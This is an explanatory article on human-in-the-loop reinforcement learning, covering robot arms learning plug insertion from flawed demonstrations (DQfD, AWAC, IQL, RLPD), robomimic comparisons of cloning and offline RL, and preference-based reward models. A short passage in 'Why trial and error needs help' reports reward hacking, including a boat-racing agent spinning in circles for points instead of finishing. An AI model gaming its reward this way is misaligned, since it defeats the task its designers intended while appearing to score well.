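# Human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning from sub-optimal demonstrations and the cost of human supervision

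## How an agent can learn from rewards, recordings and people

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called the agent learns to act by trial and error. It receives a numerical score for what it does, and over many attempts its behaviour shifts towards whatever gives a higher total. In human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning, people help the agent learn. They may record themselves doing the task, judge what the agent does, or take over the controls while it is still learning. Much of the work concerns robots, where trial and error wears out hardware, and language models, where nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. In both fields, people's help is imperfect and takes up their time.

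### A robot arm and a plug

Pushing a plug into a socket is an easy example to picture, and several research groups train real robot arms to do it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, use an arm with two cameras on its wrist. At each time step the agent receives a state, here the two camera images plus readings of the arm's position, speed and gripper and the forces acting on the arm. It responds with an action, six numbers that specify a small shift and rotation of the gripper. The rule that maps states to actions is the policy. It is usually a neural network, and it may give probabilities rather than a single choice. One attempt at the task is an episode. Liu and colleagues end an episode when the plug is in or after 300 steps. *Event2Reward* (2026) sets a limit of 190 steps and counts an attempt as a success only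 if the plug is fully seated.

The reward is the score for a single step. The simplest choice for the plug is 1 at the step when it is fully seated and 0 at every other step. What the agent should maximise, though, is the return, the sum of rewards from now to the end of the episode, with later rewards counting for less:

G(t) = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. A quick insertion is therefore worth more than a slow one, even though both end with the same reward. A lower γ makes the agent give less weight to later rewards, and at γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts.

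A value function estimates the return. V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy, and Q(s,a) is the expected return if it first takes action a in that state and then follows the policy. The difference, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), is the advantage. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) defines it as a measure of whether an action is better or worse than the policy's average action in that state. Suppose the plug hovers just left of the socket, and the policy moves right with probability 0.8 and presses down with probability 0.2. If moving right has a Q of 0.7 and pressing down has a Q of 0.2, then V is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6. Moving right has an advantage of +0.1 and pressing down has an advantage of −0.4, so training should make the policy press down less often.

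The agent learns these numbers from experience by making its estimates for successive steps more consistent with each other. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, the algorithm moves Q(s,a) slightly towards r + γ·Q(s′,a′), where a′ is an action the policy would take next. The network that holds the estimates is called the critic. The first time the plug goes in, the estimate for the final push rises. Later updates raise the estimates for the alignment before the push, and eventually for the approach from above.

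Each step produces a transition, which consists of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. An on-policy algorithm trains only on recent transitions from its own policy. An off-policy algorithm can also learn from transitions that came from elsewhere, and it stores them in a replay buffer for repeated use. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) explains that on-policy training is usually more stable, while off-policy training gets more out of each sample. Off-policy algorithms can also learn from a person steering the arm, because this produces transitions of the same form. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) train arms to insert memory cards and USB connectors. They keep one buffer for human demonstrations and another for the arm's own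 experience, and draw half of each training batch from each buffer.

The same terms apply to language models, where the state is the text so far, the action is the next piece of text, and a demonstration is an answer that a person wrote.

### Why trial and error needs help

Somebody has to supply the reward, and for most tasks that is harder than it seems. A designer who thinks the 0-or-1 signal gives too little guidance might add partial credit for bringing the plug close to the socket. The arm can then collect credit indefinitely by resting the plug against the faceplate, a centimetre from the holes. This is called reward hacking. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2024) cites the best-known case, a boat-racing game in which the agent earned the most reward by spinning in circles, on fire and ramming other boats, instead of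 finishing the race. For a household robot or a car in city traffic, it is not even clear what a designer should measure.

A plain 0-or-1 reward avoids the loophole but gives the agent almost no guidance in its search. In the simulated task of *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (2026), the plug starts 30 cm above a socket that may sit anywhere along a 10 cm line, and the insertion tolerance is 0.1 mm. The line contains a thousand stretches of 0.1 mm, and the arm must also get the other directions and the angle right. Until an attempt succeeds, every reward is zero and the update described above has no value to pass back. Luo and colleagues point out more generally that the number of samples needed grows with the range of states and actions and with the length of the task, until training on real hardware becomes impractical.

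Failures in simulation do no physical damage, whereas a real arm can damage itself or its surroundings. Liu and colleagues found that an operator has to step in when the arm's movements shrink until it oscillates around one spot, when a wrong value estimate keeps driving it away from the socket, when it runs into an obstacle during ordinary exploration, or when it gets stuck near the target. A person who knows what a plug is for can usually spot such trouble quickly, but the agent may need many more episodes to recover.

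### What people can supply

A demonstration is a recording of someone attempting the task. For the plug, the person steers the arm with a device such as a SpaceMouse, a hand controller that moves in three dimensions. Luo and colleagues collect 20 to 30 such recordings per task. The simplest way to use them is behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning that copies the recorded actions and needs no reward. Demonstrations carry a lot of information, but they take effort to give because the person has to imagine a way of doing the task and then carry it out. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contrasts this with corrections, which refer to behaviour the person has already observed. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) notes that some robots are hard for people to operate and some tasks have few skilled experts. According to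 *RLHF-Blender* (2023), people may be unable to give demonstrations at all for some continuous control problems. Demonstrations are still needed for vision-language-action models, which are large pretrained robot policies that take images and an instruction and output actions. Bıyık writes in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* that adapting one to a new task usually means collecting hundreds of high-quality recordings.

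A success label requires much less, only whether the plug is in. Liu and colleagues have a person enter this by hand during training. Luo and colleagues spend about five minutes steering the arm to gather roughly 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, then train a classifier on them that provides the reward from then on. The label is easy to give, but after a failed attempt of 190 steps it doesn't show which step went wrong.

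Someone who could never steer the arm can still rate or compare its attempts, because both tasks only require watching. A scalar rating is a number given to one piece of behaviour. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale from 1 to 10. Ratings can be inconsistent because, as Kaufmann and colleagues point out, they have no built-in reference point. The same near miss might get a 4 in the morning and a 6 after a run of worse attempts. In a preference comparison, the person sees two attempts and picks the better one. This is generally easier than rating, but a two-way choice conveys at most one bit of information, requires watching both attempts, and makes sense only if they are comparable, for instance because both began from similar positions. A reward model, which is a network trained on such judgments to predict reward, can score attempts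 that nobody has watched.

An intervention is a period in which a person takes control from the agent, and the person's actions during it are the correction. (Kaufmann and colleagues use "correction" more narrowly, for an improved version supplied after the episode.) For example, an operator who sees the plug grinding against the rim of the socket takes over, lifts the plug, realigns it and hands back control. Human effort therefore goes to the states where the policy fails, and the takeover is evidence that something had gone wrong. However, someone has to watch the arm throughout, even during long stretches when nothing needs doing, and Liu and colleagues say this leads to fatigue, uneven reaction times and high labour costs.

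These forms of input developed partly separately. Learning from demonstration is the oldest. Abbeel and Ng had inferred reward functions from recordings by 2004, and Argall and colleagues surveyed the field for robotics in 2009. Knox and Stone presented TAMER the same year. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a TAMER agent as learning from human reward signals alone, by building a model of them. In 2011 Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced DAgger, an imitation method in which an expert supplies the right actions for states the learner has reached, and two groups independently proposed learning from preferences. Christiano and colleagues combined preference learning with deep neural networks in 2017, training a reward model on people's choices between short clips of behaviour. Their paper became the standard reference for training language models with human feedback.

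### Four meanings of "sub-optimal"

A recording is sub-optimal when its actions earn less return than the best policy would. This definition covers at least four situations, and researchers do not always specify which one they mean.

One is noisy execution, where the operator has the right plan but carries it out shakily. For example, the plug heads straight for the socket, overshoots by a few millimetres and comes back. Metz and colleagues simulate this by adding random perturbations to the states and actions of good demonstrations, in proportion to how much these vary in the data. If the errors point in all directions, many noisy recordings together can still reveal the intended path.

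A slow or roundabout strategy is a systematic flaw, so averaging over more recordings from the same operator will not remove it. For example, a cautious operator might lift the plug high, pause, descend in tiny steps and seat it after 120 steps when 60 would have been enough. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the return is 0.30 instead of 0.55. Without discounting, both attempts have a return of 1, so whether the slowness counts as a flaw depends on the objective.

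Other recordings show failed attempts, in which the plug jams on the rim or slips out of the gripper. Muslimani and Taylor have roughly this kind of data in mind. They define a sub-optimal trajectory as one whose reward stays within a small margin ε of the minimum at every step, r(s,a) − r_min < ε, and they produce such data with a policy that acts at random. But a failed attempt can include good steps, as when the arm approaches correctly and jams only in the last few millimetres. Under a 0-or-1 reward, both that attempt and random flailing meet the definition, because both earn zero at every step.

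Finally, the flaw may be that the data set mixes recordings from people of different skill, such as a technician, a trainee and a visitor who has never held the controller. Such data sets often don't note who made each recording. An algorithm that copies everyone equally can't be expected to reach the technician's level. To do better, it needs a way to estimate whose recordings deserve more weight, using a reward, human judgments or regularities in the data.

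### What a recording or a judgment is worth

Good data takes human time to produce, and data that is easier to collect tends to be flawed. Muslimani and Taylor gather 50,000 transitions from a random policy without human input, whereas learning a reward from human answers can take thousands of queries. Lighter kinds of feedback than demonstrations, such as comparisons and ratings, also take human time. Bıyık observes that each comparison or rating gives so little information that a robot may need even more of them than it would need demonstrations.

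The value of a recording depends on the learning method and on what the agent can already do. Behaviour cloning copies every action in the recording where the plug jams, including the ones that jam it, so adding that recording can make the policy worse. An off-policy algorithm that receives a failure signal for the attempt can use the same transitions to lower its value estimate for pressing down at that spot, and a reward model can use them as an example of what should score badly. A flawless demonstration may be indispensable to an arm that has never found the socket, but add very little for one that already inserts the plug faster than the operator does. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a common way to combine demonstrations with human judgments, which is to initialise the reward model from demonstrations, possibly very poor ones, and then refine it with judgments that only require somebody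 to watch.

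## Starting reinforcement learning from imperfect demonstrations

If a reward is available, even just a success signal at the end of each attempt, imperfect demonstrations can help train the agent's policy, its critic, or both. Behaviour cloning trains only the policy and ignores the reward. Most of the other methods address the resulting limitations.

### The ceiling of behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning makes the recorded actions as likely as possible under the policy π by maximising the average of log π(a|s) over all recorded state-action pairs. If operators acted differently in the same state, the best-fitting policy chooses each action as often as it occurs in the data for that state. The policy therefore performs about as well as the average demonstrator, however many recordings it is trained on.

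Take a task where 70% of the demonstrations reach the goal in 10 steps and 30% reach it in 5. The reward is 1 on the step that reaches the goal, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A slow demonstration then has a return of 0.9⁹ = 0.387, and a fast one has a return of 0.9⁴ = 0.656. A clone that reproduces the mixture earns

0.7 × 0.387 + 0.3 × 0.656 = 0.468

A policy that compares the two routes by value always takes the fast one and earns 0.656, which is 40% more from the same recordings. The success rate would not show this difference.

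In practice a clone can fall below 0.468. If it always takes the most common action, it follows the slow route every time and earns 0.387. If it outputs a single action and trains on squared error, it learns the mean of the recorded actions, so when some demonstrations steer left around an obstacle and others steer right, it steers into the obstacle. Small copying errors also compound over an episode. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) found that pure imitation scored below the human demonstrator in all 42 Atari games tested.

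When a reward is available, a simple fix is to discard the recordings with low returns and clone the rest. This works perfectly in the example because the fast recordings are good from start to finish. It fails when the good parts lie in different recordings. Suppose one operator reaches a halfway point in 3 steps and then needs 7 more, while another takes 7 steps to get there and finishes in 3. Both recordings have a return of 0.387, so filtering by return can't favor either one. A learned value function, however, can assign a value of 0.81 to the quick finish from the halfway point and 0.53 to the slow one. Combining the quick approach with the quick finish takes 6 steps and earns 0.59, more than either operator did. Researchers call this stitching, and it is the main reason to learn values from flawed recordings instead of only selecting among them.

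### Why unrecorded actions look too good

When an off-policy algorithm learns from recordings, its usual update moves Q(s,a) towards r + γ·Q(s′,a′), where a′ is either drawn from the current policy or the action with the highest estimated value. This is a problem because the recordings may contain no example of a′ in s′, but the critic, a neural network, still outputs a value for it.

Suppose every recording shows operators pressing the plug straight down once it is aligned, never twisting it sideways. The critic's estimate for twisting is therefore a guess, and it might be 0.9 when the true value is 0. An algorithm that picks the action with the highest estimate will select overestimates like this one. With γ = 0.99, the target for the step before becomes 0.89, the one before that 0.88, and the error spreads back through the whole episode. An agent practising on the robot would soon try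 the twist, fail and correct the estimate. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed data set without making new attempts, so it can't correct the error this way.

Nair, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *AWAC*, tested soft actor-critic, an otherwise strong algorithm, on a simulated running task. They gave it 15 expert demonstrations and 100 weaker trajectories from a clone of the expert, but it learned only about as fast as it did without this data. When they first trained the policy by behaviour cloning, performance dropped as soon as reinforcement learning began and the head start disappeared, because the critic now guiding the policy's updates was still poor.

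The methods below differ mainly in how they deal with these unsupported estimates. They can lower the estimates, keep the policy away from the actions being estimated, avoid using the critic to evaluate those actions, or bound the error and correct it through practice.

### Demonstrations that stay in the buffer: DQfD

Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations (DQfD), the method of Hester and colleagues, pushes them down. It builds on deep Q-learning, where the agent has a small set of possible actions (18 joystick moves and button presses in Atari) and takes the one with the highest Q. Training starts with 750,000 updates on the demonstrations alone, before the agent plays at all. Each update reduces a sum of four losses:

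J(Q) = J_DQ(Q) + λ₁·J_n(Q) + λ₂·J_E(Q) + λ₃·J_L2(Q)

J_DQ is the squared error of the usual one-step update. J_n is the same kind of error calculated over ten successive rewards, so that a reward late in a recording reaches the earlier states sooner. J_L2 penalises large network weights, because a network can easily memorise a small set of demonstrations. J_E is the part that deals with unrecorded actions:

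J_E(Q) = max over a of [Q(s,a) + m(a)] − Q(s,a_E)

Here a_E is the demonstrator's action, and the margin m(a) is 0 for that action and 0.8 for every other. If the demonstrated action has a Q-value of 0.5 and an untried action has a Q-value of 0.6, the loss is 0.6 + 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.9. The loss reaches zero only when the Q-value of every other action is at least 0.8 below that of the demonstrated one. This pushes down the untested estimates for untried actions, so the Q-learning updates no longer move toward them.

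This remedy can mislead the agent when the demonstrator is flawed, because J_E treats whatever the person did as the best choice. In the example with two routes, J_E on its own is lowest when the slow action's value is 0.8 above the fast one's, although its true value is 0.27 lower, because J_E favours the action demonstrated most often regardless of reward. The Q-learning losses push the values in the other direction, and Hester and colleagues apply J_E only to the demonstrations, so the agent's own experience is free of this bias. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) reports the same problem in continuous control. It adds a cloning loss to the policy's training and notes that this prevents the policy from improving much beyond the demonstrator, since each update pulls it back toward the recorded actions. The paper then uses the learned action values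 to allow for sub-optimal demonstrations.

After pre-training, the DQfD agent plays and adds its own transitions to the buffer. These eventually overwrite its older transitions, but never the demonstrations. The algorithm samples transitions with large prediction errors more often and gives demonstrations a small bonus in sampling priority, so the share of human data it samples changes during training. In the hardest games, that share grew over time as the agent reached screens where the recordings became useful again.

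A person played each of 42 games between three and twelve times, which produced 5,574 to 75,472 transitions per game. Over the first million steps, Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations (DQfD) scored higher than the same kind of agent without demonstrations in 41 games, and the agent without them needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD beat the best human demonstration in 14 games, but in 13 it did not beat even the worst. Hester and colleagues also tested simpler ways of using the same data on two games. DQfD did better than an agent that filled its replay buffer with demonstrations and let new experience overwrite them, and better than one that mixed human and agent data without a supervised loss.

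### Copying in proportion to advantage: AWAC

Robot arms have continuous actions, so an algorithm can't list all the alternatives to a recorded action and lower the estimated value of each. Nair and colleagues' method, advantage weighted actor critic (AWAC), instead keeps the policy near the recorded actions while favouring the better ones.

The derivation has three steps. It begins by asking for the policy with the highest expected advantage in each state, subject to a limit on how far it may drift from π_β, the mixture of behaviour that produced the data:

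maximise the average of A(s,a) over actions from π, with KL(π ‖ π_β) ≤ ε

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. Solving this problem gives

π*(a|s) ∝ π_β(a|s) · exp(A(s,a)/λ)

where λ is a positive number that comes from the limit ε. The best allowed policy is thus the old mixture with each action scaled up or down according to its advantage. Finally, the policy network has to approximate π*. Nobody knows π_β as a formula, but the recorded actions are samples from it, so it is enough to train on those samples with the right weights:

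maximise the average of exp(A(s,a)/λ) · log π(a|s)

Apart from the weight, this is behaviour cloning. At the fork in the example, the average value is 0.468, so the fast action has an advantage of +0.188 and the slow one −0.081. With λ = 0.1, the weights are 6.56 and 0.45. The policy then takes the fast route 86% of the time instead of 30%, and its expected return rises from 0.468 to 0.62. With λ = 1, the weights hardly differ, and the policy takes the fast route 36% of the time, which is close to plain cloning. With a very small λ, the policy copies only the actions with the highest estimated values, including any that the critic overestimates. Nair and colleagues list choosing λ as an open difficulty.

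Because the policy learns only from actions in the buffer, it seldom proposes an unfamiliar a′ for the critic's update, which keeps the targets reasonable. Earlier offline methods imposed a similar limit by training a second network to imitate π_β. Nair and colleagues found that this network fitted the data less and less well once the agent began adding its own attempts, and that the method they tested then improved only slowly. AWAC samples the buffer directly and needs no such network. When the agent's own successes enter the buffer, the policy can learn from them and move further from the original recordings.

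The main test of AWAC used a simulated five-fingered hand that had to turn a pen, open a door and move a ball, with reward only for success. Each task came with 25 human demonstrations that succeeded but were not optimal, plus 500 trajectories from a policy trained to imitate them. AWAC solved the pen task after 120,000 steps of practice, equivalent to about 20 minutes. Most of the alternatives never solved the door and ball tasks in the time allowed. In a simulated pushing task, AWAC also benefited from 500 trajectories of random behaviour, which showed how the object moves despite containing no skill.

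The researchers tested AWAC on three tasks with real robots: turning a valve, opening a drawer and repositioning an object with a robotic hand. Each task started with 10 to 19 demonstrations, plus 50 to 500 trajectories from a policy trained to imitate them. AWAC began at a reasonable level and improved steadily with practice in all three tasks, while the alternatives improved slowly or not at all. The researchers had to build devices that reset each scene automatically, but the robots could then practise without anyone there.

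### Learning values only from recorded actions: IQL

AWAC still uses the critic to evaluate actions from the current policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) introduced implicit Q-learning (IQL), which avoids this step during value learning. IQL estimates the value of the better actions among those that people took in a state, rather than the value of the best possible action.

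For this it uses an expectile, an average that weights errors in the two directions differently. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) writes out the three losses together. In the notation used here they are:

L_V = average of |τ − 1(u<0)| · u², with u = Q(s,a) − V(s)

L_Q = average of (r + γ·V(s′) − Q(s,a))²

L_π = −average of exp(β·(Q(s,a) − V(s))) · log π(a|s)

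The term 1(u<0) equals 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.5, positive and negative errors have equal weight and V is the ordinary average. With τ = 0.7, which *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) gives as the typical setting, actions that turn out better than V have weight 0.7 and those that turn out worse have weight 0.3, so V is above the average. At the fork in the example, V is 0.468 for τ = 0.5, 0.522 for 0.7, 0.601 for 0.9 and 0.650 for 0.99. As τ rises, V approaches 0.656, the value of always going fast, and calculating it never requires an estimate for an action that nobody recorded.

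L_Q passes these values back from state to state. Its target uses V(s′) instead of the usual Q(s′,a′), which removes the a′ that caused the problem. Because this loss is symmetric, Q averages over both results when the same action sometimes works and sometimes fails. The preference for high values applies only to the choice of action. L_π then extracts a policy by the same kind of weighted cloning as in AWAC, with β in the role of 1/λ.

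According to the textbook-style overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent can improve on its data without maximising over unsupported actions. However, it can only choose among, and combine, what the recordings contain. If every operator took the same 10-step route, no setting of τ will produce the 5-step route. The agent has to find that route by practice, but in the maze experiments in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023), IQL started from a strong initial policy and struggled to improve on it.

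### Letting practice correct the errors: RLPD

Ball and colleagues asked whether an agent that is allowed to practise needs any of these restrictions. Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Prior Data (RLPD), runs soft actor-critic from scratch, with a few changes to how it uses the data. It has no pre-training or cloning loss, and it doesn't constrain the policy to stay near the recordings. Soft actor-critic had gained nothing from recordings in AWAC's running task.

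Like Luo and colleagues' arms, the agent keeps recordings and its own experience in separate buffers. After each step in the environment it stores the new transition and then carries out 20 rounds of the following update:

1. It draws 128 transitions from each buffer and joins them into one batch.
2. It picks one or two critics at random from an ensemble of ten.
3. For every transition it samples an action a′ from the current policy in s′ and computes the target y = r + γ·min Q(s′,a′), where the minimum runs over the chosen critics. In some tasks it adds a bonus for varied behaviour.
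4. It moves all ten critics towards y.

After the 20 rounds, it adjusts the policy towards actions that score well on the average of the ten critics.

The even split keeps either source from dominating the batches. If 20 demonstrations of 100 steps shared a buffer with 100,000 of the agent's own transitions, they would make up about 2% of each batch. With a million old transitions and 10,000 new ones, the new ones would make up about 1%, and the agent would hardly learn from its own mistakes. Ball and colleagues observed this second problem. When they started a single buffer with a large amount of mediocre data, the agent improved early but then levelled off. The exact share was not critical, but half gave the best compromise between speed, stability and final performance. Training only on the recordings did not work, which confirms that RLPD depends on fresh experience.

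Layer normalisation limits the critic's value estimates for unrecorded actions. It rescales the signals inside the critic network so that their overall size stays fixed, whatever state and action go in. The output is then a fixed-size vector multiplied by the weights w of the last layer, so |Q(s,a)| ≤ ‖w‖. The estimate for the sideways twist may still be wrong, but it won't be far beyond the values seen in training. The policy may therefore still try the twist. When it does, the plug doesn't go in, the failure enters the buffer, and the estimate falls. A method that discourages all unfamiliar actions would avoid the failed attempt, but it would also miss a better technique that no operator had used.

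Ball and colleagues tested how much their method depends on layer normalisation in the simulated hand tasks by giving the agent only the 22 expert recordings from a data set of 500. The full method still outperformed earlier methods that had used more data. Without layer normalisation, it made no progress on any task.

RLPD makes 20 updates per step to spread reward information from the recordings back to earlier states quickly, since it has no pre-training phase. So many updates can make a critic overfit to the few transitions it has, and the ensemble counteracts this. The ensemble worked better than dropout and weight decay, which are other common remedies, particularly where rewards were rare. Taking the minimum of two critics, a standard precaution against overestimation, helped in some tasks but hurt in others, such as the largest maze, so a new task still needs some tuning.

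Across 21 simulated tasks, RLPD matched or exceeded the best earlier method for each group. It scored 2.5 times as high as the earlier best on the door task and solved all six maze tasks in less than a third of the usual number of steps. The maze recordings contain only sub-optimal routes that an agent can stitch together, so the benefit didn't depend on expert data. Methods with a pre-trained policy were ahead for roughly the first 10,000 steps of practice, before RLPD overtook them. On a real robot, an unprepared policy can do damage during those early steps, so somebody has to watch it.

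All of these tests took place in simulation, but the method was soon used on real robots. *SERL* (2024), a software package for reinforcement learning on such robots, uses RLPD as its core algorithm because RLPD can learn from demonstrations and then keep improving. HIL-SERL (the system of Luo and colleagues) and RECAP (a method for improving vision-language-action models) build on this family of methods and add human takeovers.

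### When learning values beats copying

All of this assumes that a critic can learn something useful from people's recordings. The largest early test on human data was discouraging for the purely offline case. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the benchmark now known as robomimic. Six people (two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced) each recorded 50 demonstrations per task with a simulated arm. The less skilled groups took longer to finish. The reward was 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise.

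They compared behaviour cloning with two offline reinforcement learning methods. Batch-Constrained Q-learning (BCQ) considers only actions that resemble recorded ones, and Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) learns low value estimates for actions outside the data. They also tried cloning with a recurrent network, which gives the policy a memory of recent steps. The table shows success rates in per cent for moving a can into a bin and for placing a square nut on a peg. Each skill group contributed 100 demonstrations, and the mixed sets contain 200.

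| Task and recordings | Cloning | Cloning with memory | BCQ | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can, inexperienced | 56.7 | 92.0 | 29.3 | 4.0 |
| Can, experienced | 83.3 | 99.3 | 62.0 | 20.7 |
| Can, both groups | 76.0 | 100.0 | 48.0 | 20.7 |
| Square, inexperienced | 22.0 | 39.3 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Square, experienced | 58.7 | 66.0 | 32.0 | 0.7 |
| Square, both groups | 46.7 | 73.3 | 15.3 | 1.3 |

Plain cloning depends heavily on the demonstrator's skill. On the nut task, recordings from experienced operators gave more than twice the success rate of those from inexperienced ones. Adding the inexperienced operators' recordings to the good ones lowered the success rate from 58.7% to 46.7%, as the argument about the average demonstrator predicts. But the same addition raised the success rate of the policy with memory from 66.0% to 73.3%, possibly because people don't act on the current view alone.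 An operator who has just missed a grasp behaves differently from one who is arriving for the first time, even if the arm is in the same place, and a policy without memory has to average the two behaviors.

Adding the poor recordings halved BCQ's success rate on the nut task, even though BCQ should have been able to use the reward to tell good actions from bad ones. An even simpler test had a similar result. From each of 100 starting positions, one operator recorded a success and then a deliberate failure, throwing the can outside the bin. The reward distinguishes the two, but plain cloning, which ignores the reward, succeeded 64.0% of the time, compared with 44.7% for BCQ and 6.0% for CQL. BCQ's weakness was specific to human data. On recordings from partly trained agents, it beat cloning on both tasks, 91.3% to 65.3% in lifting a cube and 75.3% to 64.7% in moving the can.

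Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, took up this and similar findings and derived conditions under which offline reinforcement learning should win. Their analysis rests on a number C*, the largest ratio between how often the best policy visits a state and action and how often the data do. C* is 1 if the data come from the best policy and grows as the data miss more of what that policy would do. With |S| states, N recorded transitions and an effective task length H = 1/(1 − γ), the shortfall from the best possible return is at most about

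cloning: (C* − 1)·H/2 + |S|·H/N

conservative offline learning: √(C*·|S|·H/N) + C*·|S|·H/N

leaving out logarithmic factors. Only the cloning bound has a term that doesn't shrink as N grows, and this term is the ceiling in mathematical form. The bounds are loose, however. In the example with two routes, C* is about 3.3 and H is 10, so the term comes to more than 11, although no policy there can lose more than 1. They describe how the shortfall grows with flawed data and long tasks, and they apply to tables of states, not to neural networks.

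Kumar and colleagues draw several practical conclusions from this analysis. With perfect expert data and no special structure in the task, neither approach has an advantage, because neither learns what to do in states the expert never visited. Learning values helps even with near-expert data if only a few states are critical. In a wide hallway, many directions work and the agent can identify them from the reward, but at a narrow door it must do exactly what the expert did. Cloning trains the agent to match the expert everywhere. Learning values also helps if the agent starts from different positions than those in the recordings. On long tasks, noisy data that cover the states around the best route can be more useful than the same amount of flawless data, since they show what happens after a mistake. With that coverage, the shortfall from learning values grows with √H, while the shortfall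 from cloning grows with H.

Their experiments support this most clearly on three simulated grasping tasks with scripted demonstrators. Cloning flawless demonstrations succeeded in 14.5%, 17.4% and 33.2% of attempts, while CQL trained on the same number of noisy demonstrations, including failed attempts, succeeded in 85.7%, 90.3% and 92.4%. Kumar and colleagues had to tune CQL carefully to get these results, though they did so without running the policy on the task. Without tuning, CQL was often no better than cloning on expert data.

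Their results on human data look more like those of Mandlekar and colleagues. On four tasks for a simulated hand, tuned CQL scored higher than cloning with a hammer (78.1% against 71.0%) and a pen (74.1% against 73.0%) but lower with a door (79.1% against 86.3%), and both methods failed completely at relocating a ball. The two papers therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The large gains came from scripted data with noise that suited offline reinforcement learning, and neither paper shows offline reinforcement learning clearly ahead of cloning on human recordings. Tuning may still explain part of CQL's collapse in robomimic. Both studies also rely mainly on CQL and BCQ, so they are weak evidence about AWAC or IQL, and they don't cover RLPD, whose agent can test its estimates by practising.

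### A comparison from 2026

Newer work still uses the robomimic recordings. *RoMAN-Flow* (2026), for example, trains an offline method on 900 of them, 300 for each of three tasks. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) directly compare copying and value learning in *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*. They argue that a single number, whether a reward or a weight, can't adequately describe what is wrong with an action. Their method attaches a short text to each recorded step, describing the progress so far, whether the action was good, and how the movement should change. A small language model learns to predict these texts from the state and action. The policy then trains on a small expert set with the usual cloning loss, plus a penalty whenever the expert's text is less likely given the policy's action than given the expert's action.

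On eight simulated tasks, including parking a car, closing a box and inserting a peg, this method did better than CQL and TD3+BC, which combines value learning with a cloning term. The margin was large on the box task, where it succeeded 80.4% of the time, against 10.0% for CQL and 56.8% for TD3+BC. Compared with plain cloning on the small expert set, CQL did worse on all eight tasks, while TD3+BC did better on four and worse on four. When the policy was a diffusion model, which can represent several ways of doing a task, the version with value learning beat the cloning version on five of the eight. The results therefore depend on the policy network as well as on the choice between value learning and cloning.

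This comparison put reinforcement learning at a disadvantage. Cloning used a clean set of expert recordings instead of the mixture. The value-based methods had no true task reward and used numbers that Yang and colleagues had converted from the texts. A rule-based program had written those texts using features such as the distance to the object, so somebody must work out suitable rules for each new task.

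Yang and colleagues also removed the clean expert set and selected stretches of the mixed recordings in which the rules rated several actions in a row as good. On a task where the arm sweeps a block to a target, plain cloning succeeded 53.3% of the time when 22.7% of the selected data came from the expert, and 94.7% when 84.3% did. The text-based method did much better than cloning with the poorest selection (72.0%) but worse with the best (88.0%). Accurate judgments of the data thus improved success more than the more elaborate training method did, but they are hard to automate. When a general-purpose vision-language model replaced the rules in writing the texts for the box task, success fell from 80.4% to 55.2%, about the same as when the correct texts were shuffled at random.

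## Learning a reward from human judgments and poor data

The value-learning methods described so far need a reward, even if it is only a success signal. When nobody can supply one, the agent can practise using rewards predicted by a model trained on people's judgments of a small part of its behaviour. Judgments take human time, so researchers have looked for ways to train part of the reward model on recordings that nobody has to judge, including recordings of very poor behaviour.

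### From judgments to rewards

In a preference comparison, the person usually sees two segments, which are short stretches of behaviour of equal length. The reward model r̂(s,a) gives each step a number, and the sum Σr̂ over a segment σ is the segment's score. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, converts two scores into the probability that a person prefers one segment to the other:

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₀) = exp(Σr̂ over σ₁) / [exp(Σr̂ over σ₁) + exp(Σr̂ over σ₀)]

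If the predicted sums are 2 and 1, the probability is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73, so the model predicts that 73% of answers will favour the segment with the higher sum. The probability depends only on the difference between the sums. Equal sums give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

Training minimises the cross-entropy between these predictions and the answers:

L = −average of [y·log P(σ₁ ≻ σ₀) + (1 − y)·log P(σ₀ ≻ σ₁)]

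Here y is 1 if the person chose σ₁, 0 if they chose σ₀ and 0.5 for a tie. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person picks the segment with the higher sum and 1.31 if they pick the other. An unexpected answer also changes the model more, because the size of the loss gradient with respect to each sum is proportional to the probability the model assigned to the answer the person didn't give. That probability is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second.

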